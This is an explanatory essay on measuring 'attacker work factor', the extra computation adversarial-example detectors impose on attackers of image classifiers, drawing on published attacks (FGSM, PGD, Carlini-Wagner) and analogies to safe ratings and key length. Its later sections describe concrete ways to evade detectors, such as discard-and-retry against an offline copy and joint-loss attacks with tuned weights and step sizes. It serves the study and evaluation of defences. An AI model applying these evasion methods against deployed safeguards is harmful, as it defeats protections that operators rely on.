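# Attacker work factor: measuring what it costs to evade detectors of adversarial examples

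## Adversarial examples and the detectors built to catch them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. An adversarial example detector runs alongside the model and flags or rejects inputs it classifies as adversarial. An attacker who knows about the detector can often find an input that gets past both, but the search may take more computation than fooling the model alone. Attacker work factor is the effort needed to fool the defended system divided by the effort needed to fool the undefended one. Both depend on how attackers search, which depends on what the classifier computes.

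### Classifiers and perturbations

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. In the standard test case, the input is an image, stored as a list of pixel brightnesses. A neural network uses that list to compute a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and returns the most probable class. The experiments repeatedly use three image datasets: MNIST (70,000 grey handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

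The perturbation is the difference between the attacker's altered image and the original. The perturbation limit, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make. Without a limit, the task would be trivial. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which fools any classifier. Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation by the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ distance) or by the Euclidean distance between the two images (L2). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) acknowledges that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, so any limit is partly a convention.

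The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to the photograph, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, then classified it as a gibbon. The pattern shifted each pixel by .007 on the network's scale, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the result in three panels showing the clean photograph, the pattern and the altered photograph.

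Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change matters by adding up its effects across the image. Part of the network multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight, of average size m, and sums the results. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each change raises the total by εm on average, so together they raise it by εmn. The limit ε stays the same for larger images, but n grows: an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values. The attack this argument suggested works, but some researchers doubt that the argument is a complete explanation. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) cites work by Tanay and Griffin, who constructed classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples.

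### Three attacks, and how much computation each uses

The attacks below all use the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Computing it takes one forward pass through the network, from pixels to scores, and one backward pass, from the loss back to the pixels. Training uses the same method to adjust the network's weights, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Computing the gradient this way requires white-box access (full access to the model's parameters). An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers.

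The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its sign at each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full limit in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label and L the loss. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass. In 2014 it gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is a generous limit.

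Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and keeps the result within bounds. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker starts from a random point inside the limit, computes the gradient there, and takes a small step in the direction of its sign. The attacker then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the boundary (the projection) and repeats the cycle from the new image. On MNIST they ran 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 they ran 7 or 20 steps with a limit of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Their most thorough attack took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, or 2,000 gradient computations for one image.

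Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network specifically to resist attack. Increasing the attack from 40 gradient computations to 2,000 lowered its accuracy only from 93.2% to 89.3%. A single FGSM step lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Fooling an undefended classifier can therefore take very little computation, and that amount is the denominator of the work factor.

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and look for the greatest error; the Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the error and looks for the smallest perturbation. The attacker picks a target class t and searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

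‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(Z_other(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Z_t is the network's score for the target class, and Z_other is the highest score of any other class. When κ is zero, f stops falling once Z_t equals Z_other, and after that the attack can lower the total only by shrinking the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack continue until Z_t exceeds Z_other by a margin, so the network misclassifies the resulting adversarial example with more confidence.

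The constant c, which balances the two terms, is awkward to set. If it is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the search 20 times per image, adjusting c by binary search after each run. Each run took 10,000 gradient steps, for a total of 200,000 gradient computations per image. They also found that 1,000 steps per run came within 5% of the best result in 92% of cases, so 20,000 computations would usually be enough. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, and its L2 perturbations were several times smaller than those from the best earlier methods. It is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible perturbation, because gradient descent can get stuck.

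Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 that no attack took longer than a few minutes on any image, although the attacks ranged from one gradient computation to 200,000. They declined to publish exact timings. Running hundreds of attacks in parallel on one graphics processor had made their L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster, while some of the rival attacks still ran one image at a time, so differences in clock time would partly have reflected differences in code quality.

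### What a detector adds

An ordinary classifier assigns every picture it receives to one of its classes, but a system with a detector can reject the picture instead. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) describe a two-stage design that first tests the input for signs of attack and classifies it only if the test finds none. After an alarm, a self-driving car could slow down, pull over and wait for instructions, and a hospital could take a fresh scan. They also argue that in some cases a correct label would be no use to anyone, because the attacker supplied the picture and is the only person who will see the answer.

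Most detectors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless pictures a day flags 10,000 of them. If it also receives a hundred adversarial pictures a day, nearly all of its alarms are false.

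A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. A detector that rejected every input would have a perfect detection rate, and no attacker could evade it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Many papers, including *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), instead report the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other across all thresholds. A detector can score well on that measure and still miss many attacks at a threshold that keeps false positives low enough for a busy service.

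Detectors differ in where their score comes from. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes three kinds, which still cover most of the field.

The first detector is a separate network that learns to tell adversarial inputs from clean ones. Metzen and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, froze it, generated an adversarial version of each training image, and then trained a small side network to distinguish the two sets. The side network branches off a middle layer of the classifier and takes that layer's activations as input, rather than the image itself. Activations are the intermediate numbers the classifier computes on its way to an answer.

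The second kind applies a statistical test to the classifier's activations. One design, which Carlini and Wagner describe in their 2017 paper, uses the activations of the last hidden layer. If the classifier labels an image "truck", the detector measures how closely the image's activations resemble those of the trucks in the training set and flags the image if the resemblance is too weak. Miller and colleagues model the activations of several layers in a related way. They train their detector only on clean images, so it does not depend on examples of a particular attack.

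A third approach checks whether a small transformation changes the classifier's answer. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed a system that simplifies the image, for instance by reducing the number of colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels together, and classifies both versions. The two sets of probabilities should nearly agree for a clean photograph. If they differ sharply, the original was probably adversarial. A variant leaves the image unchanged and randomly switches off parts of the network, then measures how much the answers vary.

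### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know everything about a classifier but nothing about the detector beside it, so researchers consider knowledge of the detector separately. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. This attacker can train a similar detector on other data and attack that copy, and the results often fool the original too. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and can compute gradients through the classifier and the detector together. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat.

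Detection rates are easiest to measure against zero-knowledge attackers, whose attacks take no account of the detector. The tester runs a standard attack on the classifier and counts how many of the resulting examples the detector flags. Even this rate depends heavily on the attack. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector of Metzen and colleagues, it caught 99% of the examples that FGSM and another simple attack produced. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of harmless images.

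Many different perturbations within the limit will fool a given classifier, and a standard attack returns whichever one its search reaches first. A high detection rate shows that the perturbations found this way share some recognisable trait, but other perturbations might fool the classifier without it. One detector in the 2017 study worked on MNIST because the borders of the digit images are almost always black and the attack had left faint marks there. An attacker who learned of this could avoid changing the borders.

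Metzen and colleagues first tested their detector against attackers who ignored it. Its accuracy was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier below 30% accuracy (guessing would have scored 50%). They then gave the attacker the detector's gradient, so that each step moved the image partly towards misclassification and partly towards passing the detector. For some weightings of the two aims, the detector did little better than guessing while the classifier was still wrong more than 70% of the time. Retraining the detector on such attacks brought its accuracy back above 70%, but only against the kind of attack it had just trained on. Feature squeezing also did well against attackers who ignored it, reaching 99.74% accuracy. In the same year, He, Wei and colleagues (*Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2017) constructed adversarial images that the classifier labelled the same way before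 and after squeezing, so the detector, which relies on a difference between the two outputs, missed them.

An attacker who knows about a detector can always ignore that knowledge, so their best attack works at least as well as the best attack by someone who doesn't know about it. A poor detection rate against uninformed attackers is therefore enough to reject a detector, but a good one gives only an upper bound on the detection rate against informed attackers, which could be much lower.

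Recent papers mostly test their detectors against attacks designed to evade them. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks can often bypass detectors that look reliable in ordinary tests, and its final evaluation uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector jointly. *USAD* (2026) gives a PGD attacker full access to both and has it maximise the classifier's loss minus the detector's alarm statistic. The 2026 detector built on vision-language models is trained only on PGD examples, but it also separates clean images well from adversarial images made by four other attacks. None of those four attacks is designed to evade the detector, and the paper runs a separate test with a detector-aware attack.

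These evaluations measure how often an informed attacker succeeds, but not how much work each success takes. An attacker who needs one gradient computation per image is in a very different position from one who needs 200,000. If an attacker can beat a detector, how much work does the detector add to the attack?

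## What attacker work factor means and how to calculate it

Manufacturers of safes have long used a similar measure, expressed in minutes. Under UL 687, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), a safe can earn a class such as TL-15. TL stands for "tool", and according to the retailer Safe & Vault Store, the number is the net working time, in minutes, for which the safe must resist a tool attack. A TL-15 safe can still be opened, but the rating gives the owner some idea of how quickly a guard would have to arrive.

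A safe can have several of these numbers. A US rule on storing controlled drugs, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, requires a safe that withstands 10 man-minutes of forced entry, 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation. A burglar who doesn't mind leaving a wrecked door has to beat only the forced-entry figure, while one who wants the owner to notice nothing has to beat one of the other two. An attacker facing a detector is in the second burglar's position, because fooling the classifier isn't enough if the attempt raises an alarm.

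### From safes to keys and computer systems

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calling it "work factor". They advised designers to compare the work needed to get around a protection mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one guess every ten seconds would need 53 days to try them all. A computer trying a million per second would need less than half a second, so the same number of guesses is a serious obstacle only to the person typing.

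Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers. Attackers usually look for a mistake in the implementation or wait for the hardware to fail, rather than work through every possibility. It is very hard to estimate how long such a search or wait will take.

The calculation works best in cryptography. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and an attacker who can only guess will try half of them on average. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2ⁿ operations.

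Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys to search and adds very little work for the defender. The standard cipher AES scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key gives the defender roughly 40% more work and makes the attacker's search 2¹²⁸ times longer (about 3 followed by 38 zeros).

Key length has this effect because an attacker can't tell when a guess is nearly correct. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right turns the message into gibberish, just as a random key does. Searching for an adversarial example is very different, and no part of an ordinary detector works like a key bit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. An attacker who may move each one by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction has up to 17³⁰⁷² images to choose from, a number with about 3,800 digits. Yet *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense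 Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) reports that 20 steps of PGD per image reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.1% to zero. The gradient shows the attacker which way to move at every step, so they never have to search the whole space. A detector changes what the attacker is looking for, but if it has a usable gradient of its own, the attacker can follow that too.

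Even with keys, another attack may take less work than the one the designer had in mind. DES, an older cipher, has a 56-bit key, so trying every key takes 2⁵⁶ operations. If a message is encrypted twice with two different keys, trying every pair takes 2¹¹². In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a shortcut for an attacker who has one message in both its plain and its encrypted form. The attacker encrypts the plain version under every possible first key, decrypts the encrypted version under every possible second key, and looks for a match between the two sets of results. This takes about 2⁵⁷ operations, so the second key adds about one bit of security by that measure instead of 56, although the attack also needs a huge amount of storage.

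Large computer systems have no key length to calculate from, so researchers proposed measuring an attacker's effort directly. In September 2000, Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood presented a paper on "adversary work factor" at a security workshop in Ireland. They hypothesised that it was quantifiable and would reveal the relative strengths and weaknesses of information systems. Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* quotes the hypothesis and calls for work-factor ratings for software, modelled on those for safes.

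To measure this kind of work factor, someone has to attack the system. Vaughn, Henning and Siraj's *Information Assurance Measures and Metrics* describes a version from the research institute SRI International called Red Team Work Factor (a red team is a group of experts who attack a system to test it). It combines preparation time, attack time, the cost of resources and access, the man-hours needed to break a security policy, and the time taken to penetrate the system. The paper also reports on a 2001 workshop where security specialists largely agreed that such tests were among the most useful measures, although they were not truly repeatable because a second team may be cleverer or luckier than the first.

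Attacks on classifiers are easier to repeat because each one is a program. Another researcher can run the same code on the same images and count the same steps. But a person still has to choose or invent the attack, and two researchers who choose differently can get very different results.

### The ratio

Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor is an absolute cost, whereas attacker work factor is a ratio of two costs.

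Take an attack a and a success rate s, say 90%. Let B_D(a, s) be the smallest budget per input with which attack a succeeds on at least a share s of the inputs against the defended system. Let B_U(a, s) be the same quantity for the undefended classifier. Against the defended system, success means producing an evading example, one that fools the classifier and raises no alarm. Against the undefended classifier, fooling it is enough. The work factor is then

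W(s) = min_a B_D(a, s) / min_a B_U(a, s)

where min_a means the smallest value over all known attacks. The bottom half is the baseline cost. Each half has its own minimum because an attacker is free to use one attack on the bare classifier and a different one when there is a detector.

Suppose there are only two attacks. Attack A takes 1 unit of work against the undefended classifier and 10 against the defended system. The detector hardly affects Attack B, which takes 5 units without it and 5.5 with it.

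| Attack | Cost without detector | Cost with detector | Ratio for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Cheapest available | 1 (A) | 5.5 (B) | **5.5** |

Without the detector, a sensible attacker uses A, which takes 1 unit of work. With the detector, they switch to B, which takes 5.5, so the work factor is 5.5. Testing only A would give 10, because it ignores the attacker's ability to switch. Testing only B would give 1.1, because the baseline would be the work B takes without the detector, when a sensible attacker would use A.

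The work factor lies between two of these single-attack ratios. It can't exceed the ratio for the attack that takes the least work without the detector, since the attacker could keep using that attack. It can't fall below the ratio for the attack that takes the least work with the detector, because without the detector, that attack takes at least as much work as the baseline. If the same attack takes the least work in both cases, all three numbers are equal and testing that attack alone gives the right work factor, but nobody can know that it is the same attack without trying others.

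A new attack can raise or lower the work factor. If someone finds an attack C that costs 2 units against either system, the work factor drops from 5.5 to 2. If C instead fools the bare classifier for half a unit and fails against the detector, the work factor rises to 11, although the detector hasn't changed. Both costs in the ratio come from the cheapest attacks found so far, and cheaper ones may exist. People who test safes have the same problem and deal with it by using a specified set of tools. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which adopts the European standard for safes, has a section on the testing team and an annex on the attack tools. A rating earned with those tools is weak evidence of how well a safe would resist better ones.

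If the detector leaves the classifier unchanged, the work factor should never be less than 1, because every example that succeeds against the defended system also fools the undefended classifier. An attacker with a copy of the detector could therefore run the same attack on a system that has no detector and succeed with the same amount of work. A measured value below 1 means the researcher has missed an easier way to attack the undefended classifier.

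The work factor must compare the defended and undefended systems at the same success rate, and the result can depend heavily on which rate the researcher picks. For example, an attacker might need 10 steps to succeed on half the images without the detector and 20 with it, but 20 steps without it and 400 with it to succeed on 90%. The work factor is then 2 at a 50% success rate and 20 at 90%. If attacks on the defended system level off at 85% however long they run, there is no finite work factor at 90%, and that limit is the more useful result. A plot of success rate against budget for both systems shows all of this, while a single ratio compares them at only one success rate.

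### Choices that change the number

#### A given input or any input

Some attackers need a particular image to work, such as the photograph on a specific identity document. Others, such as a spammer with ten thousand pictures, can use whichever images are easiest to get past the detector.

The second kind of attacker can give up early on difficult images. If they stop after b steps and move on to the next image, the number of steps per success is the average number of steps spent per image divided by the share of images on which the attack succeeds within b steps. Suppose that every image takes 10 steps without the detector, while with it 10% of images take 10 steps and the rest take 1,000. An attacker who must succeed on nearly every image needs a budget of 1,000 steps per image, so the work factor is 100. An attacker who will accept any image stops after 10 steps each time and succeeds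 once in ten tries. That takes 100 steps per success, so the work factor of the same detector is 10 for them.

#### The perturbation limit

Attacks usually need fewer steps when the perturbation limit is larger. The reduction may differ between the two systems, so the ratio can change with the limit, and a result measured at a limit of 8 brightness levels shouldn't be compared with one measured at 16.

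The work factor also depends on when the attacker stops. The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps looking for smaller perturbations after finding one that works, but an attacker who only has to keep the perturbation under a fixed limit can stop at the first image that qualifies. If a researcher counts every step of the full search for both systems, the two counts are identical and the ratio is exactly 1, even if the detector greatly delayed the first success.

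#### The false-positive rate

A stricter threshold makes a detector harder to evade but causes more false alarms. If one detector has a work factor of 50 at a false-positive rate of 5% and another has a work factor of 20 at a rate of 1%, we can't tell from these figures which is better. The same detector could produce both results at different thresholds.

A smaller complication is that a detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags one clean image in twenty before any attack. An attacker who starts from one of those images has to remove the existing flag as well as change the label. The researcher has to decide whether to include those images in the test and report that decision.

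#### Mean or median

The work needed to attack an image often varies widely from one image to another. If an attack takes 10 steps on each of nine images and 10,000 on the tenth, the median is 10 steps and the mean is 1,009. The median describes a typical image, but the mean is the right figure for an attacker who has to succeed on all ten, because multiplying it by ten gives the total number of steps. The definition above uses the budget that reaches a stated success rate, so a success rate of 50% gives the median.

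Averaging ratios can also mislead, because it gives an image that takes few steps to attack the same weight as one that takes many. If a detector raises the number of steps from 1 to 20 for one image and leaves it at 100 for another, the average of the two ratios (20 and 1) is 10.5. But an attacker who wants both images needs 120 steps instead of 101, an increase of about 19%.

#### Runs that ended without success

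Researchers have to stop an attack at some budget, and it will not yet have succeeded on some images. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because we know that this attack would have needed more than the budget, but not how much more. The time in a safe's rating is also a lower bound, since a TL-15 safe that passes its test has held out for 15 minutes and might have lasted 16 or 60.

Suppose an attack succeeds on six of ten images after 100 steps each and fails on the other four within its limit of 1,000 steps. Leaving out the four failures gives a mean of 100 steps, which is far too low because it excludes the images that were hardest to attack. Counting each failure as 1,000 steps gives a mean of 460, which is a minimum for this attack. The median is 100 either way. If every image took 50 steps without the detector, the ratio of steps with the detector to steps without it is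 2 for this attack at a success rate of 50% and more than 20 at a success rate of 90%.

"More than 20" applies only to the attack that the researcher ran. Another attack might reach 90% in 60 steps. A censored run is therefore weak evidence that the system takes a lot of work to beat, and running the same attack for longer doesn't make the evidence much stronger.

#### Fixed cost or marginal cost

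The fixed cost is what the attacker spends once to develop the attack, and the marginal cost is what each further evading example costs. An attacker who wants N examples pays F + N·m, where F is the fixed cost and m the marginal cost. The work factor for the whole campaign is

(F_D + N·m_D) / (F_U + N·m_U)

In a hypothetical example, an attacker can download a free program that fools the undefended classifier for one cent per image. To beat the detector, they must pay a specialist $20,000 to adapt the attack, which then costs five cents per image. For a single image, the detector multiplies the attacker's cost by about two million. For a million images, the cost rises from $10,000 to $70,000, a work factor of 7. As the number of images grows further, the work factor approaches 5, the ratio of the two per-image costs.

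The answer therefore also depends on who has already attacked the system. Once the specialist publishes the code, everyone else has a fixed cost near zero and faces a work factor of 5 from the first image. Vaughn and colleagues described the same change in password attacks, which had once taken a fair amount of labour but by then could be run overnight with ready-made scripts.

### What to count

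The formula works with any unit of cost, but it won't give the same answer in each.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | Updates to the image | A step costs more when it runs through a larger system |
| Forward and backward passes | Runs through the network in each direction | Passes through different models differ in cost |
| FLOPs | Individual arithmetic operations | Some operations run in parallel far better than others |
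| Seconds | Waiting time on one machine | Hardware and the quality of the code |
| Queries | Inputs submitted to the target | Computation on the attacker's own machine |
| Money | Hardware, queries and labour together | Prices change and vary between attackers |
| Expert hours | Human work on developing the attack | Skill varies, and published code removes most of the work |

Gradient steps are the easiest unit to report, but they are also the easiest to misread because some steps take more computation than others. Most attacks on a detector minimise a joint loss, which is low only when the classifier is wrong and the detector does not flag the input. Each step therefore runs through both networks. If the detector is half as large as the classifier, and an attack needs 20 steps against the classifier alone but 100 against both, the second attack takes 5 times as many steps and about 7.5 times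 as much computation.

Counting passes helps when an attack runs the network several times before each update. Forward and backward passes need separate counts, because some attacks use only forward passes. In training, a backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the activations. An attacker who doesn't change the weights can skip the weight gradients, so a backward pass then takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

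Work measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations) can be compared between models of different sizes. Running time in seconds is closer to what an attacker experiences, but it depends on the quality of the programming as well as the difficulty of the attack.

Queries are a suitable measure of a black-box attacker's work. The service's computers run the model, so the attacker may do very little computation. The attacker's main limits are the price of each query, any cap on the number of queries, and the chance that someone notices. A detector could multiply the number of queries an attack needs while barely changing the attacker's FLOPs.

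Money is the only unit in the table that can combine computation, queries and labour, so it is the most natural one for the fixed and marginal costs above. But figures given in money date quickly. If the price of computation halves, both costs in the ratio fall and the computing part of the work factor stays the same, but a specialist's fee doesn't fall. Expert hours don't depend on prices, but they are hard to measure, as the red-team researchers found.

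#### Equal steps are not equal costs

Bakiskan and colleagues give an unusually clear account of how much work their attacks take. Their defence tries to remove the perturbation rather than detect it, but the attacker's work is measured the same way. An encoder breaks the image into small overlapping patches and describes each patch with a few features. It discards most of those features at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to control what the encoder passes on. A decoder turns the remaining features into an array the size of the original image, and an ordinary classifier labels it.

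They estimate the computation in an attack as

C = K × N_S × N_R × N_E

K is the compute needed for one backward pass. N_S is the number of steps and N_R is the number of times the attack restarts. N_E is the number of times the attacker runs the randomised system at each step to average the gradients. For a system with no randomness, N_E is 1.

Bakiskan and colleagues trained the comparison models, which were networks of ordinary design, on attacked images to make them more resistant. The attacks on these models took 100 steps from each of 50 starts, or 5,000 backward passes per image. The standard attack on the new defence took 20 steps from one start and averaged 40 gradients at each step, for 800 backward passes. But each backward pass through the new defence required 5.4 times as much computation as one through a comparison model, mainly because of the many filters in the decoder. The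 800 passes therefore required as much computation as 4,320 passes through a comparison model.

The difference in work therefore depends on the unit. The attack on the comparison models took 250 times as many gradient steps (5,000 against 20) and a little over 6 times as many backward passes, but only 16% more computation. Bakiskan and colleagues chose their settings so that each defence would face roughly the same amount of computation.

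The estimate is still incomplete because it counts only backward passes and assumes each one takes the full compute of the new defence. The strongest attack found on the full defence treated the encoder and decoder as if they did nothing during the backward pass, and computed gradients through the classifier alone. Those backward passes probably took much less compute than the factor of 5.4 implies, although the forward passes still had to go through the whole system. An exact estimate would count forward and backward passes separately.

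That attack also required training that took the same time however many images the attacker wanted. The attacker first trained a substitute system, made up of a decoder to reconstruct the original image and a classifier to go with it, then attacked that system and used the resulting images against the real defence. Bakiskan and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, using one graphics card, training a decoder took 1.2 hours, training a classifier took 1.5 hours and running an attack with the standard settings took 3.5 hours. An attacker who wanted only a few images would spend most of their time on the training.

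The choice of attack mattered far more than the amount of computation. The best direct white-box attack left the defended system with 61.28% accuracy, while the attack through the substitute, with the same number of steps and averaged gradients, left it with 39.53%. Giving the second attack five times as many steps lowered the accuracy only to 38.93%. A researcher who had put the extra computation into the first attack, and never thought of the second, could easily have concluded that the defence took a lot of computation to evade, when the attack was just weak.

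Calculating a work factor requires the whole curve of success against budget for both systems, which these figures don't provide. The attack on the ordinary classifier used 20 backward passes to bring its accuracy to zero, and the attack on the defence used the equivalent of 4,320. The ratio is 216, but it isn't a work factor because the two attacks reached very different success rates and neither budget is the smallest that would have worked. The defended system also misclassified about 20% of the test images before any attack, so those errors shouldn't be counted as successes for the attacker.

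### Measures that resemble the work factor

Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds within a given budget. An attack can succeed on every input against two detectors but take 20 steps against one and 20,000 against the other. A detector might also stop 70% of attempts without adding work to the other 30%. An attacker who can use any image then needs at most 3.3 times as much work per success, provided that failed attempts take no more work than successful ones. An attacker who needs one particular image has a 70% chance of failing. Describing how hard a detector is to evade therefore requires a work factor, a success rate and the budget used to measure that rate.

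Perturbation size doesn't measure the attacker's effort. Researchers sometimes report that a defence doubles the average perturbation, but the attacker might find the larger perturbation in the same number of steps. The increase may still be valuable if people will look at the images. With a fixed perturbation limit, this kind of defence lowers the attack's success rate, because some images that would have worked now need a perturbation over the limit.

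The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's is also different from the work factor, which compares the attacker's effort with and without the detector. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis report that crafting an attack took about 0.72 seconds per image, some 700 times as long as detecting one. Detection therefore took about a millisecond, which is useful to know for anyone running the detector. But if crafting the attack also took 0.72 seconds without the detector, the work factor was 1.

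Even with a factor of 700, the defender can use more computing time overall than the attacker, because the defender has to check every image that arrives and nearly all of them are harmless. For a service that receives a million harmless images and a hundred adversarial ones a day, detection at that speed takes about 17 minutes of computing time, while crafting the hundred attacks takes 72 seconds.

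The effort an attack takes can also be used to detect adversarial examples. In *Attack as Defense* (2021), Zhao, Chen and colleagues proposed a detector that attacks every image it receives and measures how much effort it takes to change the label. Low effort is a reason for suspicion, because standard attacks tend to stop soon after they cross the boundary between two classes, leaving the image so close to it that a small push changes the label again. Clean images usually take more effort. This measures the defender's effort, not the original attacker's. An attacker who knows about this detector could push the image further past the boundary, for instance by choosing a larger κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, and any extra steps that took would count towards the detector's work factor.

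## Where the extra computation goes when an attack must also evade a detector

The crudest way to evade a detector is to make adversarial examples with an existing attack, run each one through a copy of the detector, and discard those it flags. The attacker does this on their own computer and sends only the examples that pass to the real system. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024) point out in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* that this works even if the detector catches 99.9% of attacks, because a few thousand unrelated adversarial examples will include, on average, a few that pass.

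### The cost of discarding and retrying

Let c be the cost of crafting one adversarial example that fools the classifier, e the cost of checking it against the detector, and d the detection rate. An attacker who makes N attempts spends N(c + e) and can expect to keep N(1 − d) evading examples, so each evading example costs about

(c + e) / (1 − d)

Without the detector, each success takes c units of computation. The detector multiplies that by (1 + e/c) / (1 − d), which is close to 1/(1 − d) when checking takes little computation compared with c. A detection rate of 0.9 then multiplies the computation per success by about 10, and a rate of 0.999 multiplies it by about 1,000. These figures are averages. At a rate of 0.999, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of finding no example that evades the detector, and one who makes 3,000 still has a 5% chance.

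A slow detector makes the attack take even longer. If crafting an example takes 0.01 seconds, checking it takes 1 second and d is 0.9, each evading example takes 10.1 seconds, about 1,000 times the crafting time.

The attacker can always use this method, so it sets an upper bound on the work factor. The bound depends on which attack they use to craft the examples, and the attack that the detector misses most often may not require the least computation. Carlini and Wagner found that the side-network detector caught 99% of FGSM examples and 81% of those from their own attack. If every FGSM image fooled the classifier, an attacker using FGSM would need about 100 gradient computations per evading example. With the Carlini-Wagner attack at 20,000 computations per image, they would need about 105,000.

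The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so each has the same chance of passing regardless of the others, and that the attacker will accept any input that passes. For an attacker who needs one particular photograph to pass, a detection rate of 0.9 could mean either that each attempt has a one in ten chance of passing or that nine photographs in ten never pass with this attack. Trying again from a different random start may not help, because the new perturbation may have the same trait that the detector caught in the old one.

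Finally, the detector must stay the same, and the attacker must be able to run it offline. An attacker who can only test images on the live system triggers about 999 alarms for each success if the detection rate is 0.999. Fisher and colleagues propose choosing the detector at random for each input, so that passing an offline check no longer guarantees passing the live one.

The method can need much less computation if the attacker checks the image from every PGD step against the detector, instead of only the final image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an MNIST classifier this way. They followed only the classifier's gradient and stopped as soon as an image also passed the detector. The attack succeeded on every image once they had fixed the random numbers that the classifier normally draws.

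### One loss for two goals

If the detector does have a gradient, the attacker can use it to search for evading examples directly. The usual way is to combine the two goals in a joint loss. Metzen and colleagues had the attacker maximise

(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det

J_cls is the classifier's loss on the true label, J_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial", and σ is a weight between 0 and 1. The attacker ignores the detector at σ = 0 and the classifier at σ = 1, where they can get past the detector by leaving the image unchanged.

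Metzen and colleagues combined the signs of the classifier's and detector's gradients at each pixel. At σ = 0.3, a pixel moves by the full step size when the signs match. When they differ, it moves by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of a step in the direction that fools the classifier. For any σ below 0.5, the classifier's gradient sets the direction at every pixel, but pixels where the signs differ move more slowly.

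Metzen and colleagues found that the attack worked only with smaller steps, so they reduced the step size from one brightness level to a quarter. They limited the change to each pixel to one level, which a single full-size step could use up. With the smaller step, a pixel needs four steps to reach the limit if the signs agree and ten if they disagree throughout. Of the 11 values of σ they tried, 0.3 and 0.4 worked best. An attacker who didn't know this would have had to run the attack several times to find out.

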